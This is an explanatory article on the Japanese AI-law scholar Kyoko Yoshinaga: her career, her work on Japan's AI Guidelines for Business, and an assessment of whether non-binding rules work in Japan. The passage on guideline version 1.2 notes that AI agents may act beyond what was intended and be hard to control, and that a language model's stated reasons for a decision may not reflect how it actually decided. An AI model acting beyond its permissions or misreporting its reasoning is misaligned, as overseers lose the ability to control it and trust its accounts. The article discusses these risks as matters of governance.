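# Kyoko Yoshinaga: her career in technology law and her work on AI governance

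## Who is Kyoko Yoshinaga, and how did she come to AI governance?

Kyoko Yoshinaga is a Japanese legal scholar who works on the law and policy of artificial intelligence. She is a project associate professor at the Graduate School of Media and Governance of Keio University in Japan and is affiliated with the Institute for Technology Law & Policy at Georgetown Law in Washington. Before she became an academic, she spent twenty years at Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Tokyo think tank, where she advised Japanese ministries on rules for communications technology and cybersecurity. According to her Georgetown Law biography, *Kyoko Yoshinaga*, she originally specialized in comparative law and policy in those two fields and turned to the legal and ethical problems of AI only in recent years.

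Readers outside Japan know Yoshinaga mainly for explaining Japan's AI rules in English. As a member of an expert committee at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), she also helped draft the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's main non-binding guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI.

In a typical appearance, at the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 10 October 2023, Yoshinaga used her three minutes on a panel to go through Japan's AI principles and guidelines. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Searching for Standards* (2023) records her remark that it was "not really known worldwide" that Japan had taken the lead in proposing principles for AI research. Two years later, in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, she complained that outsiders sometimes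 mistake the Japanese approach for "hands-off" regulation. She knows these rules well but is not a disinterested guide to them, since she is partly explaining her own committee's work.

Throughout her writing, Yoshinaga uses the terms soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and codes that set expectations but are not legally binding, and hard law, meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations. The AI Guidelines for Business are soft law, so a company that ignores them does not in itself break a statute. Japan's Financial Instruments and Exchange Act is hard law, and it requires firms that trade at high speed by algorithm to register and manage their risks.

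### Twenty years at a think tank

Yoshinaga earned a bachelor's degree in law (LL.B.) at Sophia University in Tokyo and a master's (LL.M.) at the University of Tokyo. Neither Georgetown Law nor the OECD, in its expert profile *Kyoko Yoshinaga*, gives a year for either degree, so it is unclear whether she finished the master's before she joined Mitsubishi Research Institute in 2003 or while she worked there.

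In Japan, the term "think tank" often covers commercial research and consulting firms that live on contracts, many of them from government. Mitsubishi Research Institute is one of these firms. A ministry considering a new rule commonly contracts out much of the groundwork. The researchers compare how other countries handle the problem, survey the companies the rule would affect, and prepare papers for the expert committee that discusses the draft. They see much of how rules are made but have no formal power over the decisions, which are left to officials and committee members.

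It is hard to tell how much of this work Yoshinaga did herself. Georgetown Law describes her as supporting ministries in "policy and rulemaking" on communications technology and cybersecurity, and the OECD profile uses nearly the same wording. Neither names a particular ministry, rule or project from those years.

In *Perspectives on the EU AI Act and Emerging Technology Regulation*, an essay for Keio's magazine *Mita Hyoron*, Yoshinaga (2024) praised METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) for merging their separate AI guidelines into the single AI Guidelines for Business. Drawing on her many years of work for government agencies, she called it "very rare" for several ministries to issue guidelines together. Companies previously had to read two MIC documents, one on developing AI and one on using it, alongside a METI document on putting principles into practice.

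There is also little to read from the period. *Yoshinaga, Kyoko*, her entry in Keio University's database of researchers, lists two publications: a 2023 chapter on hiring algorithms, written with J.D. Schloetzer, and a 2026 paper on keeping advanced AI under human control. Neither Georgetown Law nor the OECD mentions a report or paper under her name from before 2023. This is weak evidence that she published nothing, because the Keio list is incomplete (it omits *Responsible AI and Rules*, her 2024 book with Naohiro Furukawa) and contract research for a ministry often appears under the firm's name, with no individual author. But it does mean that nobody can check her first two decades of work against a published record, as they could for a career academic.

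From 2010 to 2011, partway through those twenty years, Yoshinaga was a visiting fellow at the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School that studies law and new information technology. Her biographies do not mention what she researched there or whether her employer sent her. The centre later became a partner in the series of public discussions she started at Georgetown.

Towards the end of her time at Mitsubishi Research Institute, she moved from advising on rules to applying them, taking on compliance and risk management in the division that developed AI. The two main accounts differ slightly on her seniority. She "took on responsibility" for this work according to Georgetown Law, and "led" it according to the *Kyoko Yoshinaga* profile. Neither gives an exact date for the move.

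Both biographies emphasize this change as the reason she can approach AI governance from the perspectives of both the people who write policy and those who have to build systems under it. The claim is plausible, because a compliance officer in a development team has to turn a principle such as "fairness" into something engineers can do, and soon learns which parts of a guideline are too vague to use. But it rests on her own description of her career, which includes no account of the systems she reviewed or of anything she stopped or changed.

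Some remarks in the 2024 essay fit with such experience. Yoshinaga wrote that AI developers sometimes do not know the limits that Japan's Personal Information Protection Act and Copyright Act place on them, or have not followed the international discussion of AI ethics. She added that legal scholars tend to concentrate on regulation without knowing the technology well. She argued that departments that research AI should teach basic law and ethics alongside programming, that legal training should include basic technical literacy, and that universities could let students take degrees in more than one field. She pointed to American joint degrees as a model, and to Georgetown's master's in law and technology for people without a law degree.

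### The AI Governance Series

Yoshinaga was still at Mitsubishi Research Institute when she began to build a profile abroad in AI governance. In winter 2020 she founded the AI Governance Series at Georgetown's institute. Her partners were Anupam Chander, a Georgetown law professor, and Nikolas Guggenberger, then executive director of Yale's Information Society Project and later at the University of Houston. The series brought together academics, officials and people from companies, usually in online panels and occasionally in person.

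The panels started a few months after the founding. *(Yale Law School) AI Governance Virtual Symposium* (2021), an event notice from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, describes a discussion of corporate responsibility on 7 May 2021 as the second in the series. That makes a panel on cities' use of AI, held on 2 April 2021, the first. The organisers had held eighteen panels by July 2024, according to the listing in Georgetown Law's *AI Governance Series*, on subjects including Chinese and European AI policy, Brazil's draft AI bill, AI accidents and climate change. Yale co-hosted through 2024.

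Yoshinaga appears by name in four of the eighteen, so her part was more that of an organiser than of a regular speaker. The panel closest to her own subject took place on 8 April 2022 under the title "Towards Human-Centric AI: The Japanese Model". She moderated, with three guests from Tokyo universities:

- Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, who had helped the government to write several of its AI guidelines and principles.
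- Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo, who directed its Institute for Future Initiatives, where Yoshinaga herself is a visiting researcher.
- Toshie Takahashi of Waseda University, who studies how people, especially the young, respond to AI.

At the end, Yoshinaga asked them whether soft law would work well for regulating AI, how Japan's idea of "human-centric" AI differs from the European Union's, and what cultural progress Japan's approach to AI had seen.

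Hirano answered the first question firmly in favour of soft law. Government and companies write the guidelines together, with input from academics and consumer groups, so companies are willing to follow rules they helped set. Hirano thought hard law might do more harm than good. On the second question, Shiroyama said the EU and Japan differ mainly in their choice of legal instrument, hard law in the EU and soft law in Japan, but added that each approach also grows out of its own culture. In reply to the third, Takahashi said that people in Japan have accepted AI and that the culture has a strain of "techno-animism", a readiness to see something like a spirit in machines. Yet they do not want robots to look human, Takahashi said, or AI to act on impulse as people sometimes do.

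In her later writing, Yoshinaga tries hardest to answer the first question, and her answer has a lot in common with Hirano's. But the panel was an easy test of the idea, because Hirano was defending a method he had helped put into practice, and no one argues the other side in Georgetown Law's account of the session.

The opposite case received more attention on 3 March 2023, when US Senator Ron Wyden was the series' guest. Wyden had helped draft Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. By 2023 he was promoting the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill he had written with Congresswoman Yvette Clarke that would require companies to keep assessing their algorithms for harmful effects and to fix any they find. His examples included a hiring algorithm at Amazon. Hiring algorithms were also the subject of the chapter Yoshinaga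 published that year.

She sat on the panel that discussed the bill. Some of the discussion was sceptical about letting companies assess themselves, because similar arrangements in data privacy had a poor record. The discussion also included the opposing view that companies already regulate themselves to keep their customers' trust, and that they should publish a code of ethics and follow it strictly. Georgetown Law does not say who expressed these views, so its account does not show what Yoshinaga thought of the bill.

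The two remaining events featured people with direct influence over AI or its rules. On 15 February 2024, Yoshinaga, Chander and Guggenberger interviewed Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in stages so that the public can get used to them while the company deals with risks as they appear. He also argued for adapting models to local expectations and laws, a topic close to Yoshinaga's own field of comparing legal systems. The published summary covers Kwon's answers but doesn't identify which interviewer asked each question.

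On 9 July 2024, the same three hosts spoke with Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU AI Act. Georgetown Law has no summary of that conversation. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal three days after they spoke, and Yoshinaga's essay explaining it to Japanese readers was out by 5 August.

That essay shows the less visible half of her work, explaining foreign rules in Japan. She warned Japanese companies that the Act can apply to them even if they have no base in the EU. She also described going to Washington at the end of June to ask officials and think-tank researchers about President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. She thought many people had misread it as a move by the United States from soft law to hard law. She read it as giving orders to federal agencies without requiring specific actions from companies. Her reading is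 mostly right but slightly oversimplified, because the order also told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The posts at Keio and Georgetown

Yoshinaga left Mitsubishi Research Institute in 2023 and joined Keio University the same year. The university's database lists her in English as "Project Associate Professor (Non-tenured)", and the Japanese version, Keio University's *吉永 京子*, gives the post as fixed-term. Japanese universities generally use this kind of title for people they hire for a limited period, often with money from a particular project. It is a common way for someone with a career outside academia to enter a university.

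Keio University does not say when Yoshinaga's post there began. When she joined the Wyden panel on 3 March 2023, Georgetown Law listed only her Georgetown title. The Kyoto session took place on 10 October, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 WS #349 Searching for Standards* (2023), and the moderator introduced her there as a project associate professor at Keio. She probably started between those two dates, though the March listing may have left out a second affiliation. In October 2023 she also joined Moonshot, a national research programme whose grant she acknowledges in her later essays. The programme may have paid for her Keio post, but neither Keio nor Georgetown Law connects the two.

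She is also affiliated with the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives and, according to her OECD profile, is a visiting associate professor at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo.

Her title at Georgetown has changed over the years, and biographies copied from one another have made the order unclear. She was a non-resident senior fellow in April 2022 and in March 2023. By August 2024, her Keio essay gave her title as non-resident fellow, without the "senior". A speaker biography for an American symposium in 2025, National Fair Housing Alliance's *Kyoko Yoshinaga*, and Georgetown Law's list of fellows in August 2025 gave the same title. Her commentary of November 2025 is the first dated text to give her title as affiliate scholar. The change may have been administrative. According to the page data for her biography, Georgetown Law's *Kyoko Yoshinaga* (2025), the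 institute created the page in April 2025 in a section for distinguished and non-resident fellows and later moved it to one for affiliate scholars and fellows. None of these sources dates her first appointment at Georgetown, but she must have had some working relationship with the institute by winter 2020, when she founded the series.

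## What has she worked on as an adviser and researcher on AI?

### The AI Guidelines for Business

Yoshinaga's best-known work on AI is her contribution to the AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and METI published on 19 April 2024. In her essay for Keio's magazine, Yoshinaga lists the three documents that the ministries merged:

- The AI R&D Guidelines, nine principles that MIC released in July 2017.
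- The AI Utilization Guidelines, which MIC released in August 2019.
- METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles. Version 1.1, from January 2022, set goals for companies and gave hypothetical examples of how to meet them.

The merged text applies to almost any business that works with AI. Developers build AI systems, providers put those systems into products or services, and business users use them in their work. All three share ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and each group also has its own tasks. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), developers should keep records of their work for later checks, and providers should periodically check that customers are using a system for its proper purpose. A business that uses AI output to help evaluate a particular person should have a human make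 a reasonable judgement.

How much a company should do depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. Much of the wording is loose. For instance, businesses should inform people "to the reasonable extent necessary and technically possible". This is partly deliberate, because the same text has to suit both a robot maker and a shop with a chatbot. But two companies could do very different things and both believe they were following it. A long appendix of explanations, checklists and examples from real companies is meant to help.

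METI's expert committee had eighteen members at its second meeting in 2023, according to its membership list. Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and Yoshinaga was one of five other academics. Most of the rest came from companies, including IBM's Japanese arm and the AI developers Preferred Networks and rinna. The committee also included two lawyers from law firms and the heads of two consumer groups. Boston Consulting Group helped METI run it, probably in much the same way that Yoshinaga had supported ministries while at Mitsubishi Research Institute.

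Yoshinaga had a say in the guidelines, but her own contribution is hard to identify because many other people did too, and the official outlines do not credit any passage to an individual. METI also had a working group of eleven practitioners, most of them lawyers, and its list of the group's members does not include her. The ministries consulted about 100 other experts and invited public comments.

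She noted that ministries rarely issue guidelines together, and the later updates suggest why. MIC and METI publish one document but still have separate expert panels, so each revision has to combine proposals from both.

The guidelines have been revised three times so far. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) dates version 1.01 to 22 November 2024 and version 1.1 to 28 March 2025. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. Yoshinaga was still a member of the committee that month, although two of her biographies describe her committee work in the past tense. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body that now helps to run the committee, includes her in *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン 検討会 委員名簿* (2026), the membership list for the ninth meeting. Thirteen of the eighteen members from 2023 were still on the committee.

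The main additions in version 1.2 concern AI that acts on its own. The ministries define an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to reach a particular goal. "Physical AI" does this in the material world, through sensors and motors. MIC and METI's summary of the changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), warns that such systems may do things nobody intended, give attackers more ways in and be harder to control. Providers should therefore require human decisions at certain points and limit agents' permissions, and users should regularly check what agents have done. The ministries also warn developers that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it is producing a plausible explanation, not describing how it decided.

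According to the same summary, MIC's panels raised agents and physical AI, while METI's committee asked for clearer definitions of the three types of business and of ambiguous words such as "learning" and "data". The new passages on human control, the subject of Yoshinaga's 2026 paper, therefore seem to have started in MIC's panels rather than in her committee at METI.

Panel members also worried that the guidelines' length was making them hard to follow for small businesses and local governments. METI responded with a guide for beginners, and MIC with a simple chatbot that helps people find the relevant part. Law firms do some of this explaining for larger companies. The Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026) says companies working with agents or physical AI "must" pay careful attention to the risks in the guidelines, although the guidelines are not binding.

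### Hiring algorithms

Yoshinaga had already studied one case in which software helps to judge individuals. With Jason D. Schloetzer, she wrote *Algorithmic Hiring Systems*, a chapter in Gill-Pedro and Moberg's *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023* (2024). It deals with algorithms that companies use to find, screen, interview and select job applicants, usually in the hope of hiring faster and more accurately. According to the summary in Keio University's database, Schloetzer and Yoshinaga examine four risks:

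- The privacy of applicants' data.
- The privacy of workplace data about current and former employees.
- Bias in the algorithm's choices.
- Weak oversight of decisions that people make with an algorithm's help, from the start of the hiring process to the end.

The risk to existing employees is easy to miss. To predict who will do well in a job, a company may train an algorithm on the records of current and former employees, who gave their data for other reasons. These records can also make the algorithm biased. If managers used to give women lower ratings than they deserved, an algorithm trained on those ratings may mark down female applicants.

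The chapter takes its examples from Japan and the United States. In her 2024 essay, Yoshinaga pointed out that Japan has a general law on personal information, while the United States has no comprehensive federal one. American employers instead have to follow differing state and local rules. For example, a New York City law requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring. Yoshinaga wrote that this law reportedly does not work very well.

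To manage the risks, Schloetzer and Yoshinaga borrow from management control, the study of how managers use rules, targets and regular checks to keep an organisation working towards its goals. Their framework is meant to prompt discussion within a company about who should manage which risk. Policymakers have the difficult task of deciding how much data to let companies use. Free access to personal data would make hiring algorithms easier to develop, while strict data protection would safeguard people's rights but might slow innovation. Schloetzer and Yoshinaga look for a balance between the two.

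They also want governments to set up an oversight and coordination function for AI that would track, analyse and report on cases where algorithms cause harm. The chapter ends with seven recommendations to organisations and policymakers for reducing the risks of developing, using and overseeing hiring algorithms.

The case for tracking incidents is strong because rejected applicants often don't know that an algorithm influenced the decision, so they have little reason to complain. But a government office would also have trouble learning about failures unless companies had to report them or let someone inspect their systems. The management framework has a similar weakness, since it gives careless companies little reason to change, though it could help those that want to hire fairly.

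### The Global Partnership on AI

In January 2023, Yoshinaga became an expert at the Global Partnership on AI, which works on how to put the OECD's AI principles into practice. The partnership was founded in 2020 and became part of the OECD in mid-2024. She has worked there on the future of work, AI safety and "co-generated" data. Her biographies list her as a member of the future of work group but don't name any study, so her work on the other two subjects is easier to assess.

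Co-generated data is data that people or organisations other than its holder helped to create. For example, someone who drives a rented, internet-connected car produces data that may interest both the rental firm and the carmaker. Yoshinaga led a project on such data with Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna. They wanted to know who should have rights over it. *Data for Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports the partnership, also includes the question of whether groups as well as individuals should have these rights.

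The two leaders steered the research, but others wrote it up. Massey, Simperl and Narayan (2024), in *From co-generated data to generative AI*, were among the authors of the main report. They looked at six cases, including Instagram, the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, BMW cars owned by the rental company Europcar, and the image generator Midjourney. The Open Data Institute, a British research body that helped to deliver the project, summarises the findings:

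- People who help to create data already have various rights under copyright, data protection and sometimes labour law. There are still gaps, especially for communities and for works that people make together with AI.
- Having a right on paper often does not help much, since a website's terms and conditions can transfer a creator's rights to the company.
- With generative AI, people may not even be able to find out whether a developer used their work, because developers do not always disclose where their training data came from.

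The project's second stage focused more on law. The European Law Institute worked with the partnership between August and November 2024, according to the institute's *GPAI Project on Co-generated Data*. The work produced a separate set of principles and a report, *Copyright and Data Protection Rights in Co-Generated Input and Output* (2024), which compares the law of the European Union, the United States and Japan. The principles are for legislators drafting specific rules on generative AI, according to the partnership's *Co-generation of data* (2024). Yoshinaga is best known for defending soft law, but she has also helped to lead this project, which advises on how to write hard law.

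Yoshinaga worked more directly on AI safety. The partnership's project on Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) brought together eighteen experts under Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, according to NICT (2025), the Japanese research institute behind the partnership's Tokyo support centre. One part of the project dealt with the trustworthiness of AI models and the data behind them, and the other mapped safety risks and possible solutions. At an event during the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Yoshinaga assessed the state of AI safety and described how national AI safety institutes were working together, according to NICT's *SAFE Project*.

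She also co-wrote a SAFE report that came out that September. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and Hickok, 2025), written with at least one other expert, covers the technical and ethical sides of generative AI, including how to test models and manage their data. This report is better evidence of her own work than the data reports, for which she was a project leader and not a named author. None of these reports is official policy, because the member governments of the partnership and the OECD did not approve them.

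Yoshinaga also spoke in a session on the lessons of AI regulation at the partnership's summit in Serbia on 4 December 2024, according to the summit programme. In her 2024 essay, she wrote that she was advising CEIMIA on its second report comparing how countries regulate AI.

### Cybernetic avatars

Yoshinaga works on Goal 1 of the Moonshot programme, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency promotes. The goal is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. One way to do this is through "cybernetic avatars", which include robots and on-screen figures that people use to act somewhere else, as well as technology that extends a person's own abilities. For example, a person who cannot leave home might work in a café through a robot. Yoshinaga studies the ethical, economic, environmental, legal and social issues, which the programme shortens to E³LSI.

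The café robot alone raises several legal questions. If it spills hot coffee on a customer, the customer might have a claim against the operator, the café or the manufacturer, depending on what went wrong. If the operator lives abroad, it may be unclear which country's employment law applies. Customers may want to know who is operating the robot, while the operator may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

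These questions get harder when the avatar acts more independently. Yoshinaga's OECD profile describes cybernetic avatars as AI agents, which is narrower than the programme's usual meaning and focuses less on the human operator. A court can ask what the operator of a remote-controlled robot did, but if an agent chose its own action, the operator may not have done anything at the time. The court would then have to examine the agent's design or the decision to use it. The avatar work is therefore close to her later paper on keeping advanced AI controllable, which also considers AI inside robots.

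### The book, the ethics boards and training

*Responsible AI and Rules*, her book with Naohiro Furukawa, came out in May 2024, a month after the AI Guidelines for Business. Furukawa, a lawyer, was working at the AI company ABEJA when he served on METI's working group, so both authors had helped with the guidelines. In her essay, Yoshinaga refers readers to the book for details of how Japan adapts existing laws to AI in fields such as finance and online platforms.

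Yoshinaga also sits on the AI ethics boards of several companies as an outside expert. Georgetown Law names only SoftBank, the Japanese technology and telecoms group. Outside members can raise problems that employees might miss or prefer not to mention, but they usually can't stop a product unless the company has agreed to give them that power. Yoshinaga also helps to write guidance that covers some of the companies she advises. Advising companies gives her a better idea of what they can do in practice, but it is also a reason to be careful with her judgement of how well they behave.

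The boards fit her argument that engineers should learn some law and lawyers some technology. In the same essay, she argued that companies developing AI also need advice from philosophers, psychologists, economists and anthropologists, because AI affects society more widely than earlier information technology did. She also wanted companies to consult specialists from the field where they plan to use a system, such as healthcare or finance, since the risks differ from one use to another.

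## Why does she think non-binding rules work in Japan, and does the evidence agree?

Yoshinaga argues that Japanese companies take government guidelines seriously whether or not the law requires them to. She made this argument briefly in her August 2024 essay for Keio's magazine and more fully in her November 2025 commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research. Other experts mostly agree with her about large companies. There is much less evidence for small ones, and she gives no figures for how many companies comply.

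She is also judging guidelines that she helped to draft. She said in the essay that she sat on METI's committee, but in the commentary she praised the committee's wide membership without mentioning that she belonged to it. The commentary's biographical note doesn't mention it either.

### The reasons for starting with guidelines

In the commentary, Yoshinaga gives three reasons why Japan prefers soft law:

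- Japan has a low birth rate and an ageing population, and the government hopes AI can make up for the missing workers.
- Legislators take a long time to write a law and put it into force, and AI may have changed by then.
- Detailed rules could discourage innovation.

This is the government's own reasoning. As she points out, the preface to the AI Guidelines for Business contains the same three points, and a METI expert group had recommended in 2021 that Japan rely mainly on soft law, at least for now.

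Yoshinaga put the third reason more strongly in the essay. She wrote that listed companies in Japan tend to avoid even slight risks, so "no one would want to develop AI" if the country suddenly regulated it comprehensively by law. This seems to conflict with her view that Japanese companies fear a damaged reputation far more than legal penalties. If guidelines already influence companies almost as much as a law would, it isn't obvious why a law would deter them from developing AI when guidelines don't.

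The best reply is probably that guidelines leave more room for judgement. A company can choose measures that suit its product and explain its choice later, whereas under a detailed statute its lawyers would want to be sure in advance that the measures comply. But that is an argument against detailed rules rather than binding rules in general, since a short statute with broad duties might leave just as much room.

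Her first reason has good support. KeAi's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, a publisher's summary from October 2026, describes a review in the journal *Risk Sciences* by Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo and Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University. They found that Japan had labour shortages in fields from nursing to logistics and had fallen well behind other advanced economies in using AI. Yokoyama considers the harm from leaving AI unused a more urgent problem than the risk of using it.

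However, Yokoyama and Wang attribute the slow uptake among smaller firms to a lack of the money, technical staff and managerial authority needed to replace old systems and reorganise work around AI, rather than to fear of regulation. This doesn't refute Yoshinaga, who was writing mainly about companies that develop AI, but it suggests that light regulation won't be enough to bring AI to many of the businesses that are short of workers.

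Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University adds a reason that Yoshinaga leaves out. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Ichikawa argues that people in Japan worry less than people in the West about future AI threatening humanity, so the government has felt little pressure to regulate in advance.

Ichikawa also found that Japan's 2022 AI strategy referred to governance far less often than the strategies other countries announced between 2020 and 2022. MIC and the Cabinet Office had been publishing AI principles and guidelines since 2017, so Ichikawa does not conclude, as a critic might, that Japan chose soft law partly because it cared little about governance. The strategy also came out before ChatGPT, and a government council's 2023 summary of AI issues dealt mainly with the risks of generative AI. The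 comparison is good evidence of Japan's priorities in 2022, but it doesn't help much in judging whether companies follow the 2024 guidelines.

### Why companies might comply

Yoshinaga first points to the long relationship between Japanese government and industry. She writes that when a ministry issues a guideline, companies "tend to comply even without legal obligation". They know that ignoring it could damage their reputation, lose them government support or lead to stricter rules later. Foreign companies that ignore a guideline could face closer oversight or limits on their operations.

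Ministries also invite leading companies onto the committees that draft guidelines, and she thinks this implicitly commits the companies to the guidelines. She says many technology companies were already following the three older documents that went into the AI Guidelines for Business, but she doesn't name any of them or say how she knows.

Companies on a drafting committee can also argue for rules they would find easy to follow, and much of the guidelines is loosely worded. High compliance would then be less impressive than it sounds.

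Her main explanation is reputation. She argues that companies see public trust as essential to their survival and often treat AI ethics as part of their wider social responsibility. Foreign colleagues tell her that Japan is lucky, because in their own countries, "if it's not legally binding, no one follows it".

Yoshinaga is not alone in this view. A speaker at another session of the 2023 Internet Governance Forum said much the same thing, that non-binding guidelines work in Japan because most companies there care about their public reputation, according to the captions of IGF's *AI that We Want* (2023). The speaker gave no more evidence for this than she does.

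Yoshinaga uses data leaks as an example in the essay. She wrote that a company's reputation drops at once when the press reports that it has leaked personal information, so companies are nervous about complying with the Personal Information Protection Act. But that Act is binding, so the example shows that bad publicity can make companies take a binding law more seriously. It doesn't show whether publicity works as well without a law behind it.

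Leaks are also unusually easy to see, unlike bias in hiring software. Reputational pressure is likely to work best for failures that the public can recognise and trace to a company.

Yoshinaga also sees the privacy law as a safety net. Soft law on AI would leave more gaps in the United States, which has no equivalent federal law, than in Japan, where the government has been bringing its privacy rules closer to the EU's. Japan's law may become somewhat looser. In October 2025, Hiroki Habuka reported in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* that Japan's privacy regulator was considering an amendment to let companies share personal data without consent if they use it only to produce statistics, which would include developing AI. Habuka thinks this would greatly help developers, but says the regulator still has to work out how to make sure nobody uses the data for anything else.

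### Testing the claim

The most detailed outside evidence is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper covering nineteen countries and the European Union. None of them is home to a developer of the most advanced models. The paper is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

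The researchers looked for rules in four areas:

- Assessing risks to a whole sector or society.
- Testing models and checking claims about them.
- Banning certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches.
- Reporting serious incidents.

They worked from the original texts of 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. For each relevant provision, they recorded who had to do what, how firm the wording was and whether the document was legally binding. They used an AI model to find and classify many of the provisions, and a researcher checked each entry against the original. They also recorded when a full search of a country's rules found nothing.

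Schwab and colleagues found 25 provisions for Japan in five documents. The provisions cover all four areas, and none is in binding law. But the government's guideline on buying and using generative AI, revised in June 2026, is full of mandatory wording. Suppliers must meet testing requirements on official check sheets, and someone must verify a system before release and again after a major model update.

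A company that refuses may lose the contract, though it does not break a law. Yoshinaga had already pointed to the 2025 version of this guideline as a way to reinforce the AI Guidelines for Business, because it applies their principles to government contracts. This is probably the clearest way non-binding rules can have serious consequences in Japan, but it only affects companies that want to sell to the government.

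The paper also includes a broader claim that companies understand guidance from a Japanese ministry to mean "obey". This would strongly support Yoshinaga's view, but it comes from one expert and not from the researchers' data. They interviewed experts to check their findings for only three countries, Canada, Chile and Japan. The Japanese expert's main example was the screening of telecoms suppliers for national security. The government issued guidance that didn't name a supplier, but the industry understood which one it was aimed at.

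The expert could be Yoshinaga herself. The interviewees spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets researchers use what people tell them without naming them. Schwab and colleagues thank twelve people by name for checking the findings, and she is not among them, but they also thank others without naming them. She is known for explaining Japan's AI guidelines to foreigners, so she would have been a natural person to ask. But nothing in the interviewee's account points to her in particular, and the telecoms example does not appear in either of her essays. The account is only one person's impression, whoever gave it, and if it was Yoshinaga, the paper repeats her opinion without confirming it.

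Yoshinaga says there are "unique reasons" why soft law works in Japan, but Schwab and colleagues describe similar cases elsewhere. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert there. In the United Arab Emirates, banks follow the central bank's guidance on AI because ignoring it could put their licences at risk. An expert on Canada, by contrast, thought the country's voluntary code carried little weight because the major developers had not signed it.

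These cases suggest that guidance works when the body behind it has other power over the company, such as through a licence or a contract. Yoshinaga mentions this kind of pressure, including lost support and stricter rules, but gives at least as much credit to Japanese culture. The difference matters for other countries because a government can copy a procurement rule much more easily than a culture in which companies dread embarrassment.

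Ichikawa agrees that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms. But Ichikawa argues in the CSIS paper that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies, and that people who want to misuse AI will ignore them. The approach therefore mainly reduces harm that larger companies might cause by accident. Japan's government helped fund the paper, which makes the criticism more convincing.

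The gap for small companies is what one would expect from Yoshinaga's explanation. A small company is unlikely to have a seat on a drafting committee, and it may have no government contracts or famous name to protect. Its owner may not have read the guidelines.

Yokoyama and Wang also support her central claim, with reservations. According to KeAi, they think voluntary guidelines constrain companies in Japan because of its tradition of steering business by recommendation, its attention to reputation, and the close ties between ministries and industry. But they warn that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare, severe events. A company can neglect such a risk for years without anything going wrong, so the public and its competitors have no reason to punish it. They also worry that a law built around promoting AI could make it harder to regulate later.

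They found that large companies were still much more likely than small ones to use AI. This figure measures how many firms use AI, not how carefully they use it, so it isn't evidence about the guidelines.

The official report on Yoshinaga's session at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum also warns that companies' self-assessments may become a "box-checking exercise" without enough enforcement. The report does not attribute views to particular speakers, so it isn't clear whether she agreed.

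None of these authors measures how many Japanese companies follow the AI Guidelines for Business. Yoshinaga writes that "most" will try, and Ichikawa also writes "most", but neither gives a figure. Schwab and colleagues recorded what documents require and left the comparison with what companies do for later research. A survey would have to ask about particular steps, such as whether a company keeps test records or has a person review decisions about individuals, because the guidelines are loose enough for almost any company to say it complies.

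### The binding half of the hybrid

Yoshinaga calls Japan's system hybrid because it combines general guidelines with binding laws for particular sectors. Her first example is the Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, which requires large platforms to disclose the main factors behind their rankings. Suppose an online marketplace uses AI to rank products, and a small seller suddenly drops to the tenth page. No AI law governs how the marketplace builds its ranking system, but the disclosure gives the seller some way to find out why it dropped. Yoshinaga notes that the Act does not name AI as its target but still makes algorithms more open, because platforms depend on AI to choose what people see.

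The Financial Instruments and Exchange Act is stricter and requires high-speed traders to register. A faulty program could place thousands of orders before anyone noticed, so it makes sense to check the firm before it starts trading rather than wait for its reputation to suffer.

Some of her other examples are binding laws that make AI easier to develop and use. Japan changed its Road Traffic Act to allow level 4 automated driving, in which a car drives itself under set conditions without a person ready to take over. It also amended its copyright and privacy laws to help developers train models. These changes fit her view that Japan adapts its laws as technology develops. They are weaker support for her claim that hard law provides the system's safety and accountability, because they mainly remove restrictions.

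The sector laws also apply mostly to particular uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese law aimed at general-purpose AI. This doesn't contradict her, because they excluded defence and did not count general laws that happen to cover AI. But if the developer of a large language model is neither a trading firm nor a platform, little in her list was written with its model in mind.

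A company would still have to obey Japan's ordinary laws. Habuka explains in the CSIS report that it can face penalties if its conduct violates copyright or privacy law, for example. Under the EU's AI Act, failing to follow a required process can be an offence in itself, whereas Japan generally waits to see whether harm has occurred. Japan's approach spares careful companies a lot of paperwork, but it only works if someone notices the harm and can trace it to an AI system.

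### Agreement between countries

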